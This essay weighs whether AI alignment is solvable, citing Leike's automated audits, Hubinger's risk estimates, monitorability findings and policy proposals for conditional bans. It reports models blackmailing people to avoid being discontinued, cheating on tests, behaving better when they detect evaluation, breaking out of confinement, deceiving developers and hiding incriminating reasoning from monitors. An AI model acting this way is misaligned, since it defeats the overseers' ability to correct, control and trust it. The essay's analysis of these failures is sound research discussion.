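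Part of the case consists of worst-case theorems about checking programs, which have the limits described earlier. Other parts are about everyday use. For example, Großmann cites a result by Mattsson and colleagues that if an AI can't tell benign users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the benign users also helps the malicious ones. This is a real impossibility result with a clear assumption. Getting around it requires learning more about who is asking or accepting that the AI will be less helpful to benign users.

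Refusing to do harm can also reveal dangerous information. Großmann imagines a model that isn't allowed to attack software and is asked to write a secure chat program. The model detects a previously unknown flaw in a widely used cryptographic library and works around the faulty function in an unusual way. It hasn't attacked anything, but an expert who reads the code might be able to work out where the flaw is.

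Großmann also cites an experiment by Deckenbach and colleagues, who found that models trained on descriptions of evaluation procedures refused harmful prompts more often on safety benchmarks. This suggests that awareness of tests can make a real model's scores misleadingly good. It is evidence against relying on those scores, but it doesn't show that every future test will have the same weakness.

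Großmann also argues that rare failures matter at scale. A model that fails once in a million uses will fail 100 times a day if people use it 100 million times a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how serious the failures are, since 100 rude replies do much less harm than one successful attack on a power grid. Großmann adds that some failures could multiply, because an AI might copy itself or influence other systems. But showing that no achievable failure rate is low enough would require estimates of how often failures happen, how far they spread and how much damage they do.

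In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI as a way to get guarantees anyway. It combines a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe and a verifier that checks the AI against both. Großmann replies that the guarantee is only as good as the world model and the specification, and that an accurate model of an open, changing environment is a lot to assume. This is a strong objection to an unconditional guarantee, but a conditional one could still be valuable, as when engineers certify a bridge for a stated load.

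The paper also claims that alignment is not well defined and would not be sufficient for safety. People's values conflict and change, partly because of AI, so they don't provide a single fixed target. AI systems that seem aligned individually can also do worse together. Großmann cites Shen and colleagues, who found that organizations of several AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. These are good reasons to keep monitoring AI after its release, but they don't show that developers can't align a system with a target they have specified. Nor could anyone prove alignment impossible if the term had no definite meaning.

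Someone could accept all of Großmann's arguments about guarantees and still think that people can meet Yudkowsky's requirement in *AGI Ruin* that the risk of catastrophe be under 50%. The same arguments are much more damaging to a plan that needs every deployed system to behave well every time.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, has also said that alignment might be impossible, The Information reported in October 2026. Yampolskiy quotes an earlier statement in which Russell said that solving the safety problem well enough to move forward seemed "feasible but not easy". The two statements are compatible if the later one is about a stricter requirement. "Might be impossible" is also true of any problem that is still open as far as the speaker knows. Russell's doubt is a reason to take the possibility seriously, but it is not a proof that others can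 check.

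## Arguments that alignment is solvable

People who call alignment solvable may mean that it can be solved in principle or that it can be solved in time. Yudkowsky leans toward the first claim and doubts the second. Even if every known argument for impossibility has a gap, that supports neither claim, because it only leaves the problem open.

### A textbook from the future

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky imagines people building an aligned superintelligence with the help of a textbook from a hundred years in the future. It would contain all the simple ideas that turned out to work.

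He compares the missing ideas to a change in how engineers build neural networks. Each unit in a network adds up its inputs and applies a function to the total. For decades most networks used the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−x), an S-shaped curve. Researchers later found that a much simpler function, ReLU, max(x, 0), works far better in networks with many layers. A programmer in 1985 could have made this change in a minute if she had known about it. Training involves working out how a small change in an early layer would affect the final output, which requires multiplying the functions' slopes together across layers. The sigmoid's slope is never more than 1/4, so after 20 layers the slopes alone shrink the signal to at most (1/4)^20, or about one part in a trillion, and the early layers may learn almost nothing. ReLU's slope is 1 for every positive total, so the signal can pass through many layers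 without shrinking in this way.

The example shows that a simple solution can go unnoticed for decades, but not that alignment has one. Anyone who imagines a textbook full of working methods has already assumed that such methods exist. A real textbook from the future might instead contain a proof that no method meets the requirement and describe how people responded. The thought experiment clarifies Yudkowsky's belief that the obstacle is missing knowledge rather than a contradiction, but it gives no independent reason to agree.

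The textbook also removes two obstacles, the deadline and the lack of safe retries, because the people who wrote it have already spent the hundred years and made the failed attempts. Yudkowsky thinks either obstacle alone would be a severe challenge by historical standards, whether people had a deadline but unlimited safe retries, or a single critical try but unlimited time to prepare. He expects people to face both obstacles.

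His organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), takes the same position. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with "anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods", but they think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this. So MIRI regards alignment as unsolved and does not expect a solution in time on the present course, but this is compatible with alignment being solvable.

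### Does a safe design exist?

Remmelt Ellen, who argues that control of self-sufficient machinery must eventually fail, has asked people who call alignment "solvable in principle" to explain each word. In his experience, researchers usually assert confidently in one sentence that it is solvable, sometimes with a loose analogy. His request is fair, since anyone who claims that alignment is impossible also has to specify what they are ruling out.

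The discussion of his question includes two definitions of solvability. Under the first, alignment is solvable if a solution exists among the possible mathematical objects, whether or not people can find it. Under the second, it is solvable if there is a possible world in which it is solved. The second could require much more, because someone in that world must have found the solution and used it. But unless that world shares our laws of physics, its existence tells us little about what anyone could build in ours.

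Under the mathematical definition, it is easy to prove that alignment is solvable for some requirements. Suppose that an AI can receive only finitely many inputs, that each input includes everything the AI has observed so far, and that every input has at least one acceptable response. Then a table listing one acceptable response for each input is a design that always behaves acceptably. This proof covers even inputs that no test will ever include.

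Its second assumption is stronger than it looks, because different situations can produce the same input. A nurse and a poisoner can type the same question about a lethal dose. If obs(s) is what the AI observes in situation s, and G(r, s) means that response r is acceptable in that situation, the table exists only if

∀o ∃r ∀s (obs(s) = o → G(r, s))

A safe design exists only if, for each thing the AI might observe, some single response is acceptable in every situation where the AI would observe it. If the only requirement is to do no harm, refusing meets this condition. As Yudkowsky remarks, someone who just wants an object that does nothing dangerous could use a sponge. If the AI must also help a nurse and never help a poisoner whose request looks the same, there may be no acceptable response, and then no design meets the requirements. The more useful the AI has to be, the less obvious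 it is that the condition holds.

Nobody could build the table either, because it would need more than 10^7,000 entries for one-page inputs, and whoever filled it in would already have to know which responses were acceptable. A practical design has to get similar results from a program of reasonable size, and the proof doesn't show that such a program exists.

A looser version of the argument mistakenly infers, from the size of the space of possible minds alone, that it must contain an aligned one. The housing officer, for example, has about 10^96 possible selections of students, but none of them works if the students belong to 99 clubs.

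**Trustworthy people.** Some people are both intelligent and decent, so intelligence alone can't make decency impossible. They are better evidence than the table because they are physical objects of reasonable size. Some AI models may already be comparably decent. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on stress-testing alignment, considers choosing between what Claude 3 Opus would want if it knew more and thought more clearly and what a median person would want under the same conditions. He finds the choice close but says he would probably pick Claude.

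Trustworthy people show that alignment is possible at roughly human ability, in the situations people meet. But no person has had the abilities of a superintelligence, and people behave well partly because others can stop them. A defender of the argument could imagine a trustworthy woman thinking ten times faster, then a thousand times faster, then working alongside a million copies of herself. Each step seems small, but nobody has seen what any of them would do to her character, and the argument needs to show that she would stay trustworthy.

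**Other hard problems.** Supporters also point out that many problems once seemed hopeless and were later solved. But people remember such successes selectively, and sometimes the hoped-for solution turns out to be impossible. In 2026, mathematicians who expected to multiply matrices in close to n² steps learned that this can't be done.

How convincing these arguments are depends on how strict a standard alignment must meet. Yampolskiy requires that an AI never fail, and nobody has shown that such an AI can be built. Yudkowsky requires only an AI that can do the pivotal task with less than an even chance of killing a billion people. Alignment by this second standard is impossible in principle only if no such AI can be built, however cautiously its makers design it. That would be surprising, and nobody has given a good argument for it. It is therefore reasonable to believe that alignment by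 Yudkowsky's standard is solvable in principle, though this is still unproved.

### OpenAI's four years

AXRP's podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes OpenAI's plan, announced in July 2023, to try to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. A new "Superalignment" team led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever would build a trustworthy AI that was about as good at alignment research as a person, then use it to solve the rest of the problem.

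According to the reference site Longterm Wiki, OpenAI promised the project 20% of the computing power it had secured, then restructured the team after Sutskever and Leike left in 2024. The original team therefore lasted less than a year and a half. The four years end in July 2027.

This is weak evidence about whether four years of such work would have been enough, since the team never did four years of it. It is stronger evidence about whether some organization will keep working on the problem, which solving it in time also requires. A public commitment from a leading company did not ensure that. But Leike, who now leads alignment research at Anthropic, still recommends the team's plan.

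### Leike's evidence from current models

Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026) has the subtitle "But it increasingly looks solvable". His main evidence comes from automated audits. One AI model, the auditor, receives a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, or a shutdown that will go ahead unless people come to harm. It tries to get a second model, the one being tested, to misbehave. A third model judges the transcript. Leike calls the method very imperfect but the best measure of alignment so far.

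Leike had been nervous early in 2025. Companies were rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and receives rewards for success, and some of the resulting models cheated on programming tests or lied. In experiments, most of them would blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. Leike described his worries in an internal memo that he says "didn't age well". In the audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, was much more aligned than Anthropic's models from May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was about level with Opus 4.5.

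The largest improvement was in what Anthropic calls agentic misalignment, which includes the blackmail. Its researchers wrote training examples and practice tasks aimed at this behavior. From Sonnet 4.5 onward, the measured rate was "essentially 0".

Finding no failures in testing puts an upper limit on the true failure rate but doesn't show that it is zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − r)^n. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, so after 10,000 tests without a failure, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as one in 3,300. That would be a big success for a behavior that most models used to show. But the limit applies only to situations like the ones tested, and Anthropic had trained the models specifically to avoid this failure.

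The models might also have behaved well because they recognized the tests. Leike takes this possibility seriously but reports some evidence against it. Anthropic found and removed training data that made Opus 4.5 much more alert to being tested. The finished model noticed tests less often and also misbehaved less. If it had behaved well mainly because it recognized tests, we would expect it to behave worse when it noticed fewer of them. Leike concludes that awareness of tests has some effect, but a small one compared with the overall improvement. He limits this conclusion to Anthropic's own models.

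Leike has good evidence that developers could correct known kinds of misbehavior in the models of 2025, often with simple methods. But he writes that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what the models produce. They rely on this to write training data, check transcripts and measure progress. Once models do things that nobody understands, improving them would be like raising a score on a test that researchers can't look at and don't fully trust. Leike calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it is unsolved.

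### How hard the rest might be

Hubinger agrees that current models are mostly well aligned, and he uses a graph by his colleague Chris Olah to explain why he is still worried. The graph compares the difficulty of AI safety to that of other achievements. At the easy end, alignment is trivial or like building a steam engine. Further along it is like the Apollo program, and beyond that like settling P versus NP. Olah drew several curves, each showing a different opinion about how likely each level of difficulty is.

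Hubinger expects developers to succeed if they only have to train away problems they can easily detect, because he thinks alignment would then be no harder than building the steam engine. He doubts that alignment is as hard as P versus NP, although he thinks it could come close. His main claim is that researchers have little evidence against alignment being as hard as the Apollo program.

Whether he is right depends on how well current models would be doing if alignment were hard. Suppose someone gives a 40% chance that alignment is at the steam-engine level of difficulty or easier, 40% that it is at the Apollo level and 20% that it is at the P versus NP level. If they think trouble would come later in the hard worlds, they might put the chance of results as good as today's at 95%, 80% and 70% respectively. Seeing those results should then move their estimates only to 45%, 38% and 17%. If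 they had instead expected trouble early, and gave such good results only a 20% chance at the Apollo level and 10% at the P versus NP level, their estimates should move to 79%, 17% and 4%.

Leike had feared trouble early, from models that learned to pursue goals of their own and became deceptive as reinforcement learning expanded. Because he thought this might well happen by 2025, its absence is a real reason for him to be more optimistic. Hubinger expected the worst trouble later. In early 2024 he had listed three ways in which a model might come to have bad goals:

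| Source of the bad goals | Chance of catastrophe, early 2024 | Hubinger's view in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | Now 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning that favors a misaligned character | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that people can easily detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Has hardly begun, and is still the most worrying |

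If the three risks are independent, his first estimates imply a 32–43% chance that at least one is catastrophic. Lowering only the first risk, the only one for which he gives a new figure, reduces that chance to 29–39%. The drop is small because the good news is mostly about the risk that worried him least.

Hubinger's argument about characters, or "personas", explains why the easy cases might come first. A language model can imitate many characters, and reinforcement learning strengthens whichever ones succeed at the tasks. Some are AIs from fiction, and others are the model's best guess at how a real superintelligence would act. A weak model is bad at playing a superintelligence, so training favors the fictional characters. As models improve, the realistic characters succeed more often, and training shifts toward them. Either kind can be aligned or misaligned. Hubinger thinks the blackmail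 came from something close to the fictional kind. A misaligned realistic character would be better at hiding its misalignment.

The third risk comes from training a model on tasks such as running a company for years, where gathering money and influence helps it succeed. Enough of this training might produce an agent with lasting goals of its own. That agent would have a reason to act aligned during training, to keep its goals from being changed. If it acted aligned, its rewards would no longer depend on its goals, so training would not correct them. This sequence is plausible, but each step is a prediction about a kind of training that companies had hardly tried when Hubinger wrote.

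Experiments can give some information about the harder levels before anyone reaches them. Researchers can build a "model organism", a model with a planted fault, and test whether a method finds or removes the fault when ordinary checks on behavior can't. They can score the method because they know the fault is there. If a method kept working as the planted faults became harder to detect, that would count for more than another clean audit, because it would be less likely to happen if alignment were hard. This evidence still depends on the assumption that planted faults resemble natural ones.

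Hubinger also has hopes for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. A more capable model can act aligned more convincingly, but he sees no similar reason why it must get better at hiding its thoughts from researchers who can look inside it.

### Handing the problem to AI

Leike thinks people only need to build an AI that is as good as they are at alignment research, and aligned enough that they would trust it with the work more than themselves. They would not have to align a superintelligence directly. He argues that if people could figure out how to align superintelligence, a human-level automated researcher could too.

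If "human-level" automated researchers are as good as people at every part of the research, then it is close to true by definition that they could solve alignment if people could. But this is not evidence that people could solve it, and it doesn't establish when a solution would arrive. If alignment is impossible, the automated researchers will fail too, although they might prove this.

The plan requires AI to become good enough to do the research before it becomes too capable for people to check. Leike expects this order because alignment research is his team's own field, so they should be able to follow a human-level researcher's work in it. He also sees the change as gradual. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code and doing most of the transcript reading. Claude models since Sonnet 3.7 had also passed the team's brainstorming interview for applicants.

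Hubinger also supports the plan, but he is less sure that automating the research can come before solving the hard problems, because developers need to align the automated researcher before they can rely on it, and that might already require solving some of them. He adds that people who haven't worked on those problems themselves can't tell how well the AI is doing on them.

Research tasks are hard to automate when nobody has a reliable way to grade the answer. Leike says his team spent much of 2025 on these "fuzzy" tasks and made little progress. In January he wrote that decisions requiring taste take up only a very small fraction of research time. In April, when Anthropic published its experiment with nine copies of Claude, Leike (2026) wrote that most alignment research "is not very crisp" and takes taste to evaluate. Both can be true, since a project may need only a few hours of judgment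 but fail without them.

Even a small human share of the research limits how much AI can speed it up. If AI did 95% of the research instantly and people still needed the usual time for the other 5%, the work would go only 20 times faster, so a hundred-year project would take five years. Leike suggests several ways to shrink the human share, such as training models on examples of good taste, or letting them try many unpromising ideas and sorting through the results afterwards.

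He also suggests having models repeat the most interesting results many times to gain confidence in them. A reader of his essay replied that this would not catch mistakes that all copies of a model make. Human science corrects itself because different groups make different errors and criticize one another, whereas copies of one model tend to think alike.

The reader added that people can't just pick out the judgment calls and check only those. A model that writes a new program for an experiment makes dozens of them, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention. This objection seems to me at least as serious as the question of taste. It is a reason not to rely on one family of models without outside checks, but it doesn't show that automated research must fail. The UK AI Security Institute's alignment team is also skeptical of easy versions of the plan, as the title of a paper by Bowkis,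 Marie_DB and colleagues (2026) shows, *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*.

### Changing estimates in 2026

Early in 2026 several researchers became much more hopeful about alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that in January David Dalrymple, a program director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new figure assumes no further progress on alignment. He thought current models were more aligned than he had expected, and he was optimistic about using trusted AI to oversee stronger AI.

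This change reduces the odds of extinction by a factor of about 12. To justify it, the new evidence would have to be about 12 times as likely if AI won't cause extinction as if it will. Good behavior from present models can't be that informative if we would probably see it in both cases. If its probability were 95% in the safe case and 80% in the other, a starting estimate of 45% should fall only to about 41%. Dalrymple's change makes sense if he had expected trouble by now, or if he also changed his mind about how AI works. Someone who never expected early trouble shouldn't adopt his new figure because of the same results.

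Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from it, because progress has been smooth and no single new model will suddenly be able to overpower everyone else. If he is right, the "first critical try" never arrives in the form Yudkowsky fears, and alignment becomes much more like ordinary engineering. Smooth progress so far is evidence for his view, but it is weaker evidence about a period when AI does most of the research and each generation of models may arrive much sooner.

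Transformer found less optimism about that period. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research group Redwood Research, said basic methods of overseeing stronger models had worked better than he expected, but that a lot "starts breaking down" once models far exceed human ability.

Later events were a harder test of the optimists' assumptions. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) report that AI agents at OpenAI began to break out of confinement in May and were hacking other companies by July. They say groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. This resembles the behavior that Hubinger feared from training on long tasks, although it doesn't establish that the agents had lasting goals of their own.

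In September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than the company's earlier models. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes how the model invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

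On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company had found high levels of deception in the model, and that it would go beyond its instructions without checking back. OpenAI planned to build later versions on the same base model while it worked on these faults.

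The cancellation supports part of the optimists' case. OpenAI's tests found the problem, the company held the model back, and it could try again, which is how Garriga-Alonso expects alignment to work. But the model was more deceptive than its predecessors, even though the audits had shown steady improvement a year earlier. Developers therefore could not count on each new model to continue the trend that encouraged Leike. Catching this failure also doesn't show how many others the testers missed.

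Hubinger had called the misalignment of 2025 the easy version, partly because the models wrote their bad intentions into their chain of thought, the reasoning they produce before an answer. By autumn 2026 this advantage was shrinking. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra found that the model could control its written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

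*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) presents measurements that the UK AI Security Institute published on 2 December. Many of the properties that let people catch an agent's misbehavior were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. The institute had warned of such a change in May, in a report based partly on 25 expert interviews and introduced in *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* Taylor and colleagues write that "alignment is not solved", which makes oversight more important as a safeguard.

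These findings weaken the assumption in Leike's plan that people could follow the work of a human-level automated researcher because they understand the field. They may understand the field and still not see why the model chose one experiment over another. "Easy mode" could then end before models are superhuman. Weaker monitoring also makes good test results less informative, because bad goals would be less likely to show up in them, though it doesn't show that a model has bad goals.

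Dalrymple's estimate predates all of this. Hubinger was still pessimistic in September, when he put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at over 10%. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) treats that figure as an example of people making up a number, and Harford is right that it isn't based on any measurement. According to Ali (2026), Hubinger also said that Anthropic still had no plan to solve the problem. Since he supports automating the research, he presumably means that Anthropic doesn't know how to do the hard parts, even with AI to help.

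Paul Christiano, who now heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a similar assessment in November. Patel (2026) summarizes his view in *Paul Christiano*: no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI will find the solution while rapidly improving itself. Combining approaches could give better odds than any one alone, but approaches that all need people to understand what the AI is doing could easily fail together.

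Christiano also thinks that, if nobody slows down, there is a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence able to overthrow the government will be built within a year. If the human share of alignment research would take five years, as in the calculation above, the solution would come four years late. People can shorten the research by automating more of it, or allow more time by building the superintelligence later. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that international coordination and much more safety work could bring it down to 7%. Russell has also said that safe AI is possible but that companies won't produce it without regulation.

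## The costs of each mistake

Companies and governments have to decide what to do about superintelligence before anyone knows whether alignment is solvable. They might treat a solvable problem as impossible and give up on an approach that would have worked. Or they might count on a solution that doesn't exist, or one that is possible in principle but won't arrive in time.

### Giving up too early

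In his 2008 essay on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky described a vicious circle in which people don't try to solve a problem because it seems impossible, so they never gain the understanding that would make it seem less so. Looking back on his own work in AI, he thought he had overestimated the difficulty of almost every important problem. This is one person's experience, but the circle is plausible. It is also hard for the people in it to notice, because if nobody works on a problem, nobody runs the experiments that could show it is solvable. Each further year without a solution can even look like more evidence that the problem is impossible, although a year in which nobody tried is not evidence.

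A funder who believes that alignment is impossible has no reason to pay for research on it, and a student who believes the same has no reason to enter the field. Believing that a solution exists but will come too late can have a similar effect. By 2024, MIRI had put policy and communications ahead of technical alignment research because it believed that only a worldwide shutdown of frontier AI development would prevent disaster. This was a sensible use of its staff if MIRI was right about the time available, but if it was wrong, one of the oldest groups in a small field cut back research that might have helped.

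In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the belief that doom is inevitable "both a false and self-fulfilling belief". It could fulfill itself by discouraging people who would otherwise have made AI safer. But pessimists about alignment can also help prevent the disaster they predict, if they think nobody can control a superintelligence and persuade governments not to allow one.

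The most dangerous response is to call safety impossible and build the system anyway. Yudkowsky came close to this in the late 1990s. He ignored the problem of making AI friendly and looked for the fastest way to build AI, partly because it seemed impossible to deceive a superintelligence about the right course of action. He later called this kind of reasoning deranged, because a requirement still applies when the engineer can't meet it.

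Giving up is sometimes right. Yudkowsky calls knowing when to lose hope an important skill, and he thinks most people should usually stick to problems that look possible. If alignment is impossible, the people working on it will never reach their goal, but their work could still be useful. Großmann, who argues that alignment can't be guaranteed, thinks that much of the research gives useful insight into how models fail. A few thousand careers spent on an unsolvable problem would also be a small loss compared with what a misaligned superintelligence could destroy, so it makes sense to keep looking for a solution even if the chance of finding one is low. This argument doesn't justify building a superintelligence on the same low chance.

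### Counting on a solution

A company that expects to solve alignment has a reason to start building before alignment is solved. The same expectation may lead investors to fund the company, researchers to join it, and lawmakers to leave it alone.

Some critics think safety research encourages this. The title of Scientific American's *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence* sums up their case. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published in November 2026 as Anthropic prepared to go public, accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build AI that improves itself. The signatories include MIRI's president, Nate Soares, who wants development to stop, and Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who has campaigned to speed it up. Their signatures are evidence that distrust of Anthropic is wide, but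 not that the signatories agree on whether safe superintelligence is possible.

Safety work could mislead people. If a developer trains away the misbehavior that its tests detect, customers might see a polite and reliable product and conclude that the developer could also handle a superintelligence. Leike's audits of current models don't justify that conclusion.

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that it expected some of the most serious problems to appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers would therefore need access to powerful AI to learn whether it could be made safe. Anthropic admitted that this forced a difficult trade-off, because research meant to improve safety could speed up the release of dangerous systems.

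Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that good practices spread. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few recruits do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this dynamic but replies that Anthropic also draws rivals into a race to superintelligence, and that even the standards it sets are "woefully inadequate".

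Whether safety work does more harm than good depends on what developers would do without it. If they would have stopped, the work has removed an obstacle to a dangerous project, but if they would have continued anyway, it has probably made the project safer. It also matters whether the work can produce bad results that someone acts on. If failing a test would never delay a release, the test can only reassure people. OpenAI, by contrast, withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of bad test results.

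Großmann points out that people who are waiting for a solution "that may never come" may also put off measures they need now. For example, AI agents could send public offices more comments and applications than the staff can read, even if every agent were aligned with its user. Governments can prepare for that without knowing whether alignment is solvable.

### When going ahead pays

Suppose a government has to decide whether to let a company build a superintelligence. If a solution to alignment arrives in time, going ahead gains G. If it doesn't, going ahead loses L. Holding back gains and loses nothing. If p is the probability that a solution arrives in time, the expected result of going ahead is pG − (1 − p)L. This is positive only if

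p > L / (L + G)

If, for illustration, the loss L is 100 and the gain G is 10, p has to be above 100/110, or about 0.91, for the expected result to be a gain. At p = 0.95 the expected result is a gain of 4.5, at 0.9 it is a loss of 1, and at 0.5 it is a loss of 45. Someone who thinks the possible loss is 1,000, a hundred times the gain, needs p to be above 0.99.

The formula accounts for whether alignment is solvable in principle only as part of p. Let s be the probability that a solution exists, and t the probability that people will find and use it in time if it does. Then p = s × t. Proving that a solution exists would make s equal to 1, but the government would still need t to be above 0.91. Even if s and t are each 0.95, p is only about 0.90, so going ahead still loses on average.

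**Waiting.** Extra time helps if researchers can use it to raise t. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says the pause some people proposed in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show such behavior, and he thinks even one or two extra years of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

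With L at 100 and G at 10, raising p by one percentage point adds 1.1 to the project's expected value, or 11% of G. Even a delay with serious drawbacks can therefore be worthwhile. But going ahead after a worthwhile delay may still be a mistake. If waiting raises p from 0.5 to 0.8, the expected loss from going ahead falls from 45 to 12, and holding back is still better.

The government could instead refuse permission until someone has a solution. Then p doesn't need to be high in advance, because if nobody finds a solution, the government loses only the cost of the research and the benefits of a superintelligence it couldn't have built safely. But it does need a reliable way to recognize a solution. Suppose half of all proposed solutions would work, and reviewers approve 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Out of 100 proposals, they approve 45 that would work and 5 that wouldn't. An approved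 proposal then works with probability 0.9, which is slightly too low. If the reviewers approved only 2% of the proposals that wouldn't work, the probability would be 45/46, or about 0.98, and the government could go ahead.

The calculation leaves out the possibility that someone else will build the system, so holding back may not be worth zero. Amodei argues that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build it first. Suppose a careful company has a 0.6 chance of a timely solution, and a careless rival with a 0.5 chance of one will build if the careful company doesn't. Going ahead then has an expected loss of 34, and holding back has an expected loss of 45. The careful company can conclude that it should build, even though an agreement binding both companies to hold back would reduce the loss to zero. This is why people who want a halt mostly address governments rather than individual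 companies.

The gains and losses also fall on different people. The post *The perpetual technological cage* argues that, without a global consensus, everyone will share the risks of superintelligence but not the benefits. A company that expects to receive the whole gain of 10 but counts only 20 of the 100 as its own loss needs p to be only above 0.67, so it could calculate correctly and still make a decision that is terrible for everyone else.

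The value of p depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, so each plan needs its own estimate. Amodei rejects the picture of "grim cosmic dice" with a set probability of disaster for this reason. The calculation also treats building a series of systems as a single all-or-nothing choice.

### Bans that end and bans that might not

Several proposed policies would allow developers to build AI only once a safety problem is solved. Großmann quotes MIRI's 2026 call to stop AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved".

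The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* presents the October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban only on developing superintelligence, to last until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures, including those of five Nobel laureates.

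Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* includes an exchange in which the policy analyst Dean Ball objected to a ban "until proven safe", because he didn't see how existing research could proceed under it. Ball said he would have stayed silent if the signatories had asked for a permanent ban. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who supposed that the drafters had added the condition as a compromise to win over people like Ball.

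Ball's worry would be serious if researchers could learn how to make a superintelligence safe only by building one, since nobody could then meet the condition without breaking the ban. But the Statement lets researchers study weaker systems. The word "proven" also comes from Ball, not the Statement. Mowshowitz, who signed the Statement, doubts that anyone can ever prove a superintelligence safe. He wants the risk to be very low but doesn't require it to be zero, as with most other technologies.

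Yampolskiy also supports a pause that would last until someone solves control. In the episode *Roman Yampolskiy* of The INTO THE IMPOSSIBLE Podcast, he said that the pause will become a permanent ban if he is right that control is unsolvable. If he is wrong, he said, he will get utopia in ten years and be happy to be wrong. This is a good argument for such a pause, because optimists and pessimists can support the same law without agreeing on whether control is solvable.

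But a conditional ban could become permanent even if a solution exists. Researchers might never find it, or might find it and fail to convince others that it works. Experts might agree that it works while the public still refuses to accept it. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both of the Statement's conditions. How long the ban lasts also depends on how strict the standard is. Mowshowitz would lift the ban if the risk were very small, but that would not meet Yampolskiy's standard, which allows no failures at all.

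The evidence could remain inconclusive for decades, and during that time whether anyone may build depends on who bears the burden of proof. MIRI, Yampolskiy and the signatories of the Statement all put it on the people who want to build. In TIME in March 2023, Yudkowsky wrote that if people held the field of artificial general intelligence to the standards of rigor they apply to a bridge, they would shut it down the next day.

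Anthropic's position is harder to classify. In 2023 it described three kinds of scenario. In optimistic ones, existing techniques are largely sufficient for alignment. In intermediate ones, disaster is possible but enough focused work can prevent it. In pessimistic ones, AI safety is "an essentially unsolvable problem", and people must not develop or deploy very advanced AI. Anthropic said that in a pessimistic scenario it would collect evidence that safety techniques don't work and "sound the alarm". It would treat the failure of its own techniques as a key sign of such a scenario, and it would act as if it might be in one until it had sufficient evidence to the contrary.

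That puts the burden of proof on anyone who says AI can be made safe, although Anthropic went on building more capable models. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Under this rule the company continues until it is persuaded that safety is impossible, so the burden moves to the pessimists, who may be unable to meet it in time. Anthropic itself warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. Believing safe AI is possible also doesn't justify going ahead by itself, because the decision depends on whether the safety methods will be ready.

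Amodei takes the timing seriously. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. It also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects focused on areas such as alignment. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that six weeks is substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

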